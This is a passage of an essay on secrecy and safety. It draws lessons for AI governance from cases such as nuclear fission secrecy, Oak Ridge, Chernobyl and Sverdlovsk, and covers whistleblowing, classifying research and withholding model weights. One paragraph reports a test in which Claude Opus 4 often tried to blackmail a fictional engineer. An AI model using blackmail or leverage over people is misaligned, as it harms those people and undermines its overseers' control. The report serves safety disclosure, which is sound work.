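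These accounts are too few and too informal to show how much important work is missing. They also describe a somewhat different kind of secrecy. DuPont hid evidence that its product was dangerous, but an AI company might also hide a way to make everyone's products safer. The post cites interviews in which employees in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good.

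Companies that publish bad news about their products can suffer for it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test scenario. The report led to alarming headlines about Claude, though Anthropic soon reported that other developers' models behaved similarly in such tests. A developer that tested less carefully or disclosed less would have avoided the bad press. The number of faults a company reports is therefore a poor guide to how safe its products are, as is the number of papers it publishes.

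### Can employees speak?

Much of the tobacco evidence reached the public because Williams broke his duty of confidentiality. OpenAI used to restrict even criticism by former employees. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

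Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing it, with his signature on them. Within days OpenAI removed the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

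California's frontier AI law now meets part of this request. Since January 2026, it has barred developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing them for reporting it. These protections apply even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

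But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a suspected legal violation. The AI law protects reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists or the public.

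The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger. But it applies only to breaches of the law. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees and contractors nationwide when they report AI dangers to the government.

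## Did secrecy about nuclear fission slow the spread of the bomb?

The companies that hid the dangers of lead and PFOA were mostly protecting their profits. The physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission secret in 1939 had a better reason, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. Their campaign is probably the strongest historical case for withholding scientific results.

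In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron can split and release energy. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of neutron chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought, correctly at the time, that his scheme for a chain reaction would not work.

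### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from the physicists' papers and interviews. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

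On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also studying fission, and warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said he might send a cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing, but he did not yet ask Joliot to stop. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

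Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to secure priority, but the journals would not print them until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan resembled the old academies' sealed notes, except that trusted colleagues could read the papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

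Joliot called the plan very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard explained that the report concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot answered that he wanted to publish. On 22 April his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature*. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

The French had several reasons for rejecting the plan. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team doubted that every laboratory would keep a pact proposed by two refugees, and feared that losing priority would cost them money for research on nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany. Joliot later wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. This is a serious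 objection, since any capable group outside the pact can publish first. Poor diplomacy also contributed to the refusal. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them.

The April paper alarmed physicists in Britain and Germany, who wrote to their governments, and the German war office soon had a secret fission project. Joliot's silence would probably have delayed this by months rather than years. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission.

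### The physicists censor themselves

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans carried on. Szilard asked the US government to do something about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard was already trying to limit publication. In February he had held back his own paper on reactor design. He recognised that withholding work was harder for physicists who had not yet made their names, and proposed paying younger ones extra for doing so. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper explaining how a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The scientists who discovered it had not seen the connection with fission, and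 scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

That month Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited group. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The committee had no legal power, but within weeks it had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. In a 1946 letter, the Army asked for the release of withheld research that no longer endangered national security (APS News, 2024).

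Secrecy had mixed results. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the plutonium route themselves in July 1940, only two months after Turner. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. They could have found a strong hint in the neptunium paper three years earlier, but they saw its importance only after the spies told them about plutonium.

### The graphite error

The most famous of the withheld results was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, a unit that expresses the chance of a nucleus capturing a neutron. This was low enough to make a graphite reactor look possible. Fermi lost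 his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked too.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg. They built a sphere from the purest graphite that German industry made in large quantities, put a neutron source inside, and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. This distance, the diffusion length L, came to 36 cm. They then used the formula

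σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ measures absorption, σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and N is the number of atoms in a given volume. The answer was 9.2 millibarns. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the correct diffusion length as about 50 cm. Because L is squared, a length of 50 cm would have cut Bothe's answer to about 4.8.

Bothe knew that impurities might absorb some neutrons, so he burned some graphite and tested the ash. The ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, which left about 7.5 for the carbon. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe's figure had a margin of error of 1, and he concluded that graphite was unsuitable. But his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and much of the boron had escaped as vapour during the burning.

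Fermi's figure was less than half of Bothe's, and seeing it would have given Bothe a good reason to look for impurities again. The Germans turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. On this account, secrecy worked by withholding a measurement that could have alerted the Germans to their mistake, even though it would not have shown them how to build a reactor.

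*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) disputes that the mistake was decisive. Park, Herzele and Koeth translated the German reports and found that Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen had detected the boron by April 1941. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged his finding but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. By then the army wanted only projects that would help win the war soon.

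Germany's best graphite was poor. Using modern data, Park and colleagues calculate its neutron absorption at about 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in Fermi's first working reactor. American manufacturers had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and got the highest wartime priority for processing it. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind.

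Park and colleagues make the better case. If Fermi had published in 1940, the Germans might have begun looking for cleaner coke sooner, but their imports had already stopped. They might also have overlooked the paper. Ord notes that Soviet physicists described graphite's merits as a moderator in the *Physical Review* that same year and apparently no one abroad noticed, though Fermi's name would have attracted more attention.

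Bothe could have found his mistake without American help. He had used a scattering value of 4 barns, although a Cambridge laboratory had measured 4.8. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had averaged the two main measurements and known about Hanle's result on boron, he would have got 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, well below the limit. But the German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never directly learned of Hanle's result. Germany's own secrecy may have preserved the error at least as effectively as America's did. British physicists also misjudged graphite until the Americans corrected them.

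The wartime secrecy held against Germany. The Allies secretly recorded captured German physicists in 1945, and the excerpts in Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) suggest that the physicists had no specific knowledge of the American programme.

### How the Soviet Union found out

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov guessed from a lack of publications that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In 1940, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. While serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to a university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, he found that everyone he knew to be working on fission no longer appeared in the journals, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

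Physicists' silence about fission was informative because they normally published their results. An AI company that already withholds most of its methods reveals less by withholding another, though rivals may still notice when a well-known researcher suddenly stops publishing.

Soviet spies learned much more than Flerov could. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of Britain's research on the bomb. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme reported that the latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

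Some of the most useful intelligence was very short. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator formed a uniform mixture. They calculated, correctly, that these would need enriched uranium, which was extremely hard to make. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. They went back to the problem and almost immediately realized that they could arrange lumps of uranium in a lattice. Fermi's number might have corrected Bothe's error in the same way.

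The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Houghton writes that the test came almost four years earlier than American national security experts had expected.

### Publishing some of it on purpose

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the bomb by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it because thousands of scientists would soon return to civilian life and talk about their work. The public account made clear which information they could discuss and which they could be imprisoned for disclosing.

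*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) described how uranium was separated, reactors were built and plutonium was produced, and even recounted Szilard's campaign. It also disclosed that the Columbia group had settled on uranium and graphite by June 1940. It left out implosion, the difficult technique that set off the plutonium bomb.

The first edition of the Smyth Report had one sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The government removed that sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem. The government might have done better to leave the sentence in. Anyone who edits a published safety document takes the same risk, and software now makes the versions trivial to compare.

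### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than Breit's committee. It placed nearly all information about making nuclear weapons and fissile material in a category called Restricted Data. Such information is "born secret", which means that it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. The government must act to release it, not to classify it. (The same rules could also hide accidents and radiation exposures from the people at risk.)

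In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without security clearance, had worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that much nuclear secrecy was pointless. A federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war.

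The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland's article was worth reading.

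In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Dale Corson, examined whether open research was helping the Soviet military. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but that universities and scientific papers accounted for very little of the harm. The panel recommended strict controls on narrow areas and openness everywhere else. For doubtful cases, it proposed limited restrictions only if all of these were true:

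- The field was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- The technology had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Many AI training methods would meet the first condition and might meet the next two. They would often fail the last, because Chinese companies develop and publish their own methods. The weights of an unreleased frontier model come much closer to meeting it, since only one company has them.

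### What researchers conclude for AI

*New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard that Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published the summary and works on the dangers of advanced AI. Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because that project fell far behind for other reasons. His secret patent did not keep the idea quiet or alert the military to it.

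Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak within about two months to two years, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. He concludes that a company cannot count on building a very powerful model and then using its lead to make the model safe, so it should do the safety research while it builds the model.

Ord acknowledges that Soviet spying was unusually successful, partly because many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally. His estimate also concerns ideas rather than model weights. The Soviets still needed almost four years to build a bomb after Fuchs described one to them in detail, whereas a thief with enough computers could run stolen weights almost at once.

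*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds disagreement about secrecy. Among those reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages deliberation inside organisations and the trust that countries need to cooperate. Hatz defends the analogy even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful, but almost any comparison could be defended this way.

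### Should governments classify AI research?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the United States could classify dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Government agencies would decide which kinds of research to classify, and anyone who published classified research would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets. Mark and Scher point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no widely publicised report describes a terrorist group with one, though they acknowledge that the law's contribution to this limited spread may be indirect.

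Mark and Scher expect the law to face trouble in court, because American judges presume that an order blocking publication in advance is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, as it tried to do in the *Progressive* case. The danger of a hydrogen bomb is easier to explain to a judge than that of a training method that might contribute to an uncontrollable model in a few years. Mark and Scher think the constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights, so the law would be easier to defend when applied to weights, whose theft would also do the most harm.

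Classification could also stop researchers from correcting one another, as it seems to have done with Bothe and Hanle. One country's secrecy may also worry another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible future in which countries restrain AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. That would require security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening.

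### Who has to wait?

Secrecy delays only people who have no other way to get what they want. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this for AI. Suppose a company withholds a model that could help both attackers and defenders of computer systems. Each group may eventually get a substitute by stealing the weights, building its own model or using a foreign one. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is:

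1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute model are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Releasing the model would therefore give new access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. But it would also help nearly all the casual criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model. Nobody can recall the weights after release.

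Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing a model's weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access before release in 31%, keeping control in 18%, and releasing with minimal restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping control was best in 32%. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the inputs. The comparison is more useful for considering who would have to wait for access. Withholding a bomb design in the 1940s did little to hinder defenders, because hardly anyone needed one to defend a city, but a hospital protecting its computers may need the same AI model as its attackers.

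Distillation is another way to get a substitute. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Its model can pick up some of the stronger one's abilities, even though the developer never sees the weights or the original training methods. Classifying research papers would not stop this, because the answers come from a product that is for sale.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation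 was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several, and public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear secrets were only a small part of what a country needed to build a bomb. Separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while scientific work took about 8%. At its peak the project employed around 125,000 people. After the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord notes that uranium seized in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, which is comparable to the time historians think the spies saved. Much of the delay that people credit to secrecy may therefore have come from the scarcity of materials.

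AI has no close equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips are scarce, and some of the works Hatz reviewed propose controlling them in a similar way. But ordinary businesses also use these chips, and running a finished model takes far fewer than training it.

Groves could also restrict what people learned because they all worked for one secret programme with one customer. Frontier AI developers are private companies in several countries. They compete for the same researchers, who take what they know with them when they change jobs. The companies also sell access to their models to millions of strangers.

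Finally, model weights are easy to copy. A company that recovers a stolen hard drive cannot tell how many copies the thief has made, whereas a government that recovers stolen plutonium can weigh it to check whether any is missing.

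## What did classified programmes hide from the people at risk?

General Groves compartmentalised the Manhattan Project so that no spy could learn the whole design of the bomb. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, the policy also kept workers from learning that the uranium could kill them even before it was made into a bomb.

Few people at Oak Ridge knew what their work was for. According to *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2006), the chemist Bill Wilcox and his colleagues had to call uranium "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment. The bomb's designers were at Los Alamos in New Mexico. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes that laboratory's isolation from the project's other sites as a basic policy. Its scientists wanted a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. In November 1943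 they got permission for their director, Robert Oppenheimer, to visit.

### Uranium in water

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a junior group leader at Los Alamos, says that chemists at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong. His colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why, and the Army objected but eventually let him. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

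The Army had estimated that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium, and knew that the plant would never hold that much. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman estimated that as little as a hundredth of that amount was dangerous in solution. The danger was a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby, rather than an explosion like Hiroshima's.

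Oppenheimer had one group calculate how much material in solution could safely collect in one place, and another do the same for dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled up in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The plant could reduce the danger with simple remedies, such as adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to its solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

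The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant.

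Segrè remembered his part differently. He said Oppenheimer sent him and the chemist Richard Dodson specifically to look for places where uranium might build up, and that they corrected several dangerous ones themselves. They had orders not to reveal secrets but decided that bending the rules was better than a nuclear accident. Both men gave their accounts decades later, and Feynman loved a good story, so the details are uncertain. But both said the cause was that the people handling the uranium had not been told enough to recognise the danger.

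The hazard led to an accident in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction. The reaction irradiated eight workers, who all survived.

Feynman gives another example from Los Alamos, where young Army engineers ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them, they finished nine in three months. They also began fixing errors faster by recalculating only the cards near a mistake. Some of the improvement probably came from better management, because the previous head of the group had been distracted by playing with the machines.

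### Plutonium injections and the fear of lawsuits

The Army had a genuine security reason for not discussing neutrons at Oak Ridge, but officials had a worse reason for hiding some of the programme's medical research.

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it so they could set safe limits for workers. The first patient, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker in hospital at Oak Ridge after a car accident.

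In 1947, two officials who objected to releasing documents on human experiments were worried about lawsuits, not about helping a foreign power build a bomb. On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission sent a memo to Oak Ridge saying that no document on the experiments should be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that such work should be classified as secret. A few weeks earlier, an official reviewing a paper on the plutonium injections had warned of "a devastating lawsuit".

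The patients' names became widely known only in 1993, when Eileen Welsome published them in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in October 1995. The committee found that the doctors had not expected the injections to benefit the patients. With one possible exception, the patients had not been told they were part of such an experiment, so they could not have consented.

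The committee identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer that were unlikely to have hurt anyone, so the plutonium cases were not typical. But the committee concluded that officials had sometimes used secrecy to avoid embarrassment or legal liability. It recommended apologies and compensation where such secrecy had denied people the chance to pursue a complaint.

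The plutonium results helped protect workers, because specialists used them in setting exposure limits. But the government could have told the patients what was in their bodies without revealing how to build a weapon.

### The control rods at Ignalina

Operators of Soviet RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, faced a danger that the designers knew about. Operators shut the reactor down by pushing in control rods that absorbed neutrons. Each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing section. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it.

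Water absorbs some neutrons, but graphite absorbs hardly any. As the rod started back in, its graphite section pushed water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorbing section could make up for it. An emergency shutdown that inserted many rods together from the top could therefore briefly increase the reaction in the lower part of the core.

Engineers saw this effect in 1983 while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group, the chief designer's organisation then told other RBMK plants that it intended to restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but it never did. The matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

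Those conditions occurred at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods during a test, and the reactor exploded seconds after they pressed the emergency shutdown button. INSAG-7 attributes the accident to the rods and also to other features of the reactor's physics and the unusual state the operators had put it in.

The designers had written to the plants, so the problem was not completely hidden, but they had not made the danger clear to operators or ensured that anyone changed the rods or the rules. After the accident, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and the advisory group largely accepted this in its first report in 1986. INSAG-7 corrected that account six years later, after more information had come out.

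### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept their notes and tissue samples. These showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

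Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had considered the meat explanation plausible during the 1980s. In 1992 and 1993 he visited the city with a team of American and Russian researchers, who interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had lived and worked. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow zone running south from the military laboratory, and that farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, just before the first people fell ill.

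Meselson's team concluded that the laboratory had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had already acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, but the map provided evidence that did not depend on his word.

Some victims fell ill as much as six weeks after the release. Antibiotics work best against inhaled anthrax before symptoms begin, so an immediate warning would probably have saved lives. Local health workers distributed antibiotics and vaccinated people, but only after the outbreak was under way.

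At Oak Ridge, the Army could warn workers by disclosing a few facts about neutrons. In Sverdlovsk, an honest warning would have exposed an entire biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. The Soviet military therefore had much more reason to keep quiet when people most needed to know.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Secret programmes have also investigated their own dangers well. In summer 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss the theory of the bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world.

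Hans Bethe, who was also at the meeting, soon found good reasons to think this was impossible. For the reaction to spread, fusion would have to produce energy faster than the hot air lost it, and the air would lose too much as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They deliberately made assumptions that favoured a runaway reaction and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

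The report rightly acknowledged at the end that its argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, which made further work "highly desirable". Physicists had studied the question before the first bomb test, but this careful written version is dated August 1946, a year after the test and too late to inform the decision to go ahead.

Several capable people had checked the answer, and they would have died along with everyone else if it was wrong. Los Alamos was also unusually open internally. Hawkins and colleagues describe a weekly colloquium that gave staff scientists who attended regularly a generally complete picture of the laboratory's work. They call the colloquium the greatest apparent security hazard among the laboratory's internal channels, and a considerable departure from the usual handling of military secrets.

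The public had no say in whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The same small community of weapons physicists that got the most frightening calculation right later made a serious mistake in another. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and its designers expected a yield of about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

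### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has kept its reactor designs secret since the 1950s and reports that it has never had a reactor accident in thousands of reactor-years of operation. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme until 1982, put his own representatives in shipyards and laboratories, and they reported directly to him. Ships' captains had to write to him about problems. Examining boards tested crews at sea, and a crew that failed could lose permission to operate its reactor until it retrained.

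Some outsiders also had access to the secrets, including the Atomic Energy Commission's independent safety advisers, who reviewed naval reactor designs. The Navy published regular reports on workers' radiation doses and the radioactivity released into harbours, so people living near a naval base could learn something about their exposure even though they could not see the reactor designs.

The Navy supplied much of this record, and it has not always been open about accidents at sea. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a burst pipe had probably flooded the engine room and led to a reactor shutdown, which left the crew without the power to reach the surface. Most of the inquiry's evidence stayed secret until 2020, when the Navy began releasing it after a retired submarine captain sued.

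Soviet submarine reactors were at least as secret as American ones and much more dangerous. In 1961 a coolant leak aboard the *K-19* gave eight sailors fatal radiation doses within hours. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people. Both navies kept their reactors secret, so secrecy cannot explain why the American fleet was safer. Differences in engineering and money must be part of the reason.

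Rickover's inspectors knew how the reactors worked, reported to someone outside the ship, and could help stop a crew from operating one. The Berkeley physicists also had the knowledge, and Oppenheimer took Teller's worry seriously enough to report it to his superior. At Oak Ridge, nobody had both the knowledge and the authority until Segrè and Feynman arrived. The RBMK designers knew about the problem with the control rods but never made the plants act on it. In the plutonium experiments, the officials responsible for the secret stood to lose from a lawsuit if they revealed it, so they were poor judges of what the patients should know.

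Having operators share the danger also helps, but only if they know about it. The Navy's crews lived beside their reactors and trained for years to understand them, while Chernobyl's operators were just as close to theirs but didn't know what the shutdown button might do.

### Does secrecy get worse with time?

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, argued in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy can help a country briefly but weakens it in the long run. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions, not the publication of every technical detail.

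He argues first that a secret programme loses the criticism of outside experts, who might suggest a better approach or spot a fault. Its own dissenters cannot call on those experts either, so managers can settle technical disputes by rank, budget or friendship. Secrecy also protects managers from embarrassment and makes waste and self-interest easier to tolerate. The people who should notice the decline often benefit from it, and if they move to another secret project, they take their bad habits with them.

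This need not happen immediately. A project that recruits its staff from open universities gets people who are used to criticising one another, and a war gives them a strong reason to behave well. Kantrowitz could therefore accept that the Manhattan Project succeeded and still expect a permanent secret institution to deteriorate. The decline would also be hard to see in time, because early success earns the institution a good reputation while the damage builds up slowly.

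Critics have replied that the essay gives few examples. Companies routinely develop products in secret, and some secret agencies and defence contractors have worked for decades, without any clear decline in quality. The harm from secrecy might stay roughly constant, and a government could reasonably accept it indefinitely if the benefit was large enough.

The cases here fit the first part of Kantrowitz's argument much better than the second. Cutting people off from criticism did preserve mistakes at Oak Ridge and in the Soviet reactor programme. But the plutonium injections began during the war, when the emergency should have encouraged good behaviour, and the Navy's reactor programme kept its standards high for decades. Strong internal inspection seems able to slow or prevent the decline. This is hard to test because an institution that had declined badly would also be good at hiding the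 evidence.

The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks. A manufacturer may keep a product secret during development, but customers eventually use it and complain, a check that is missing when a company builds something only for its own use.

### AI models that stay inside the company

AI companies now use some powerful models extensively without releasing them. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that this internal and often private development is a serious threat to society. Bengio is a pioneer of modern AI, and Stix works on AI governance at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

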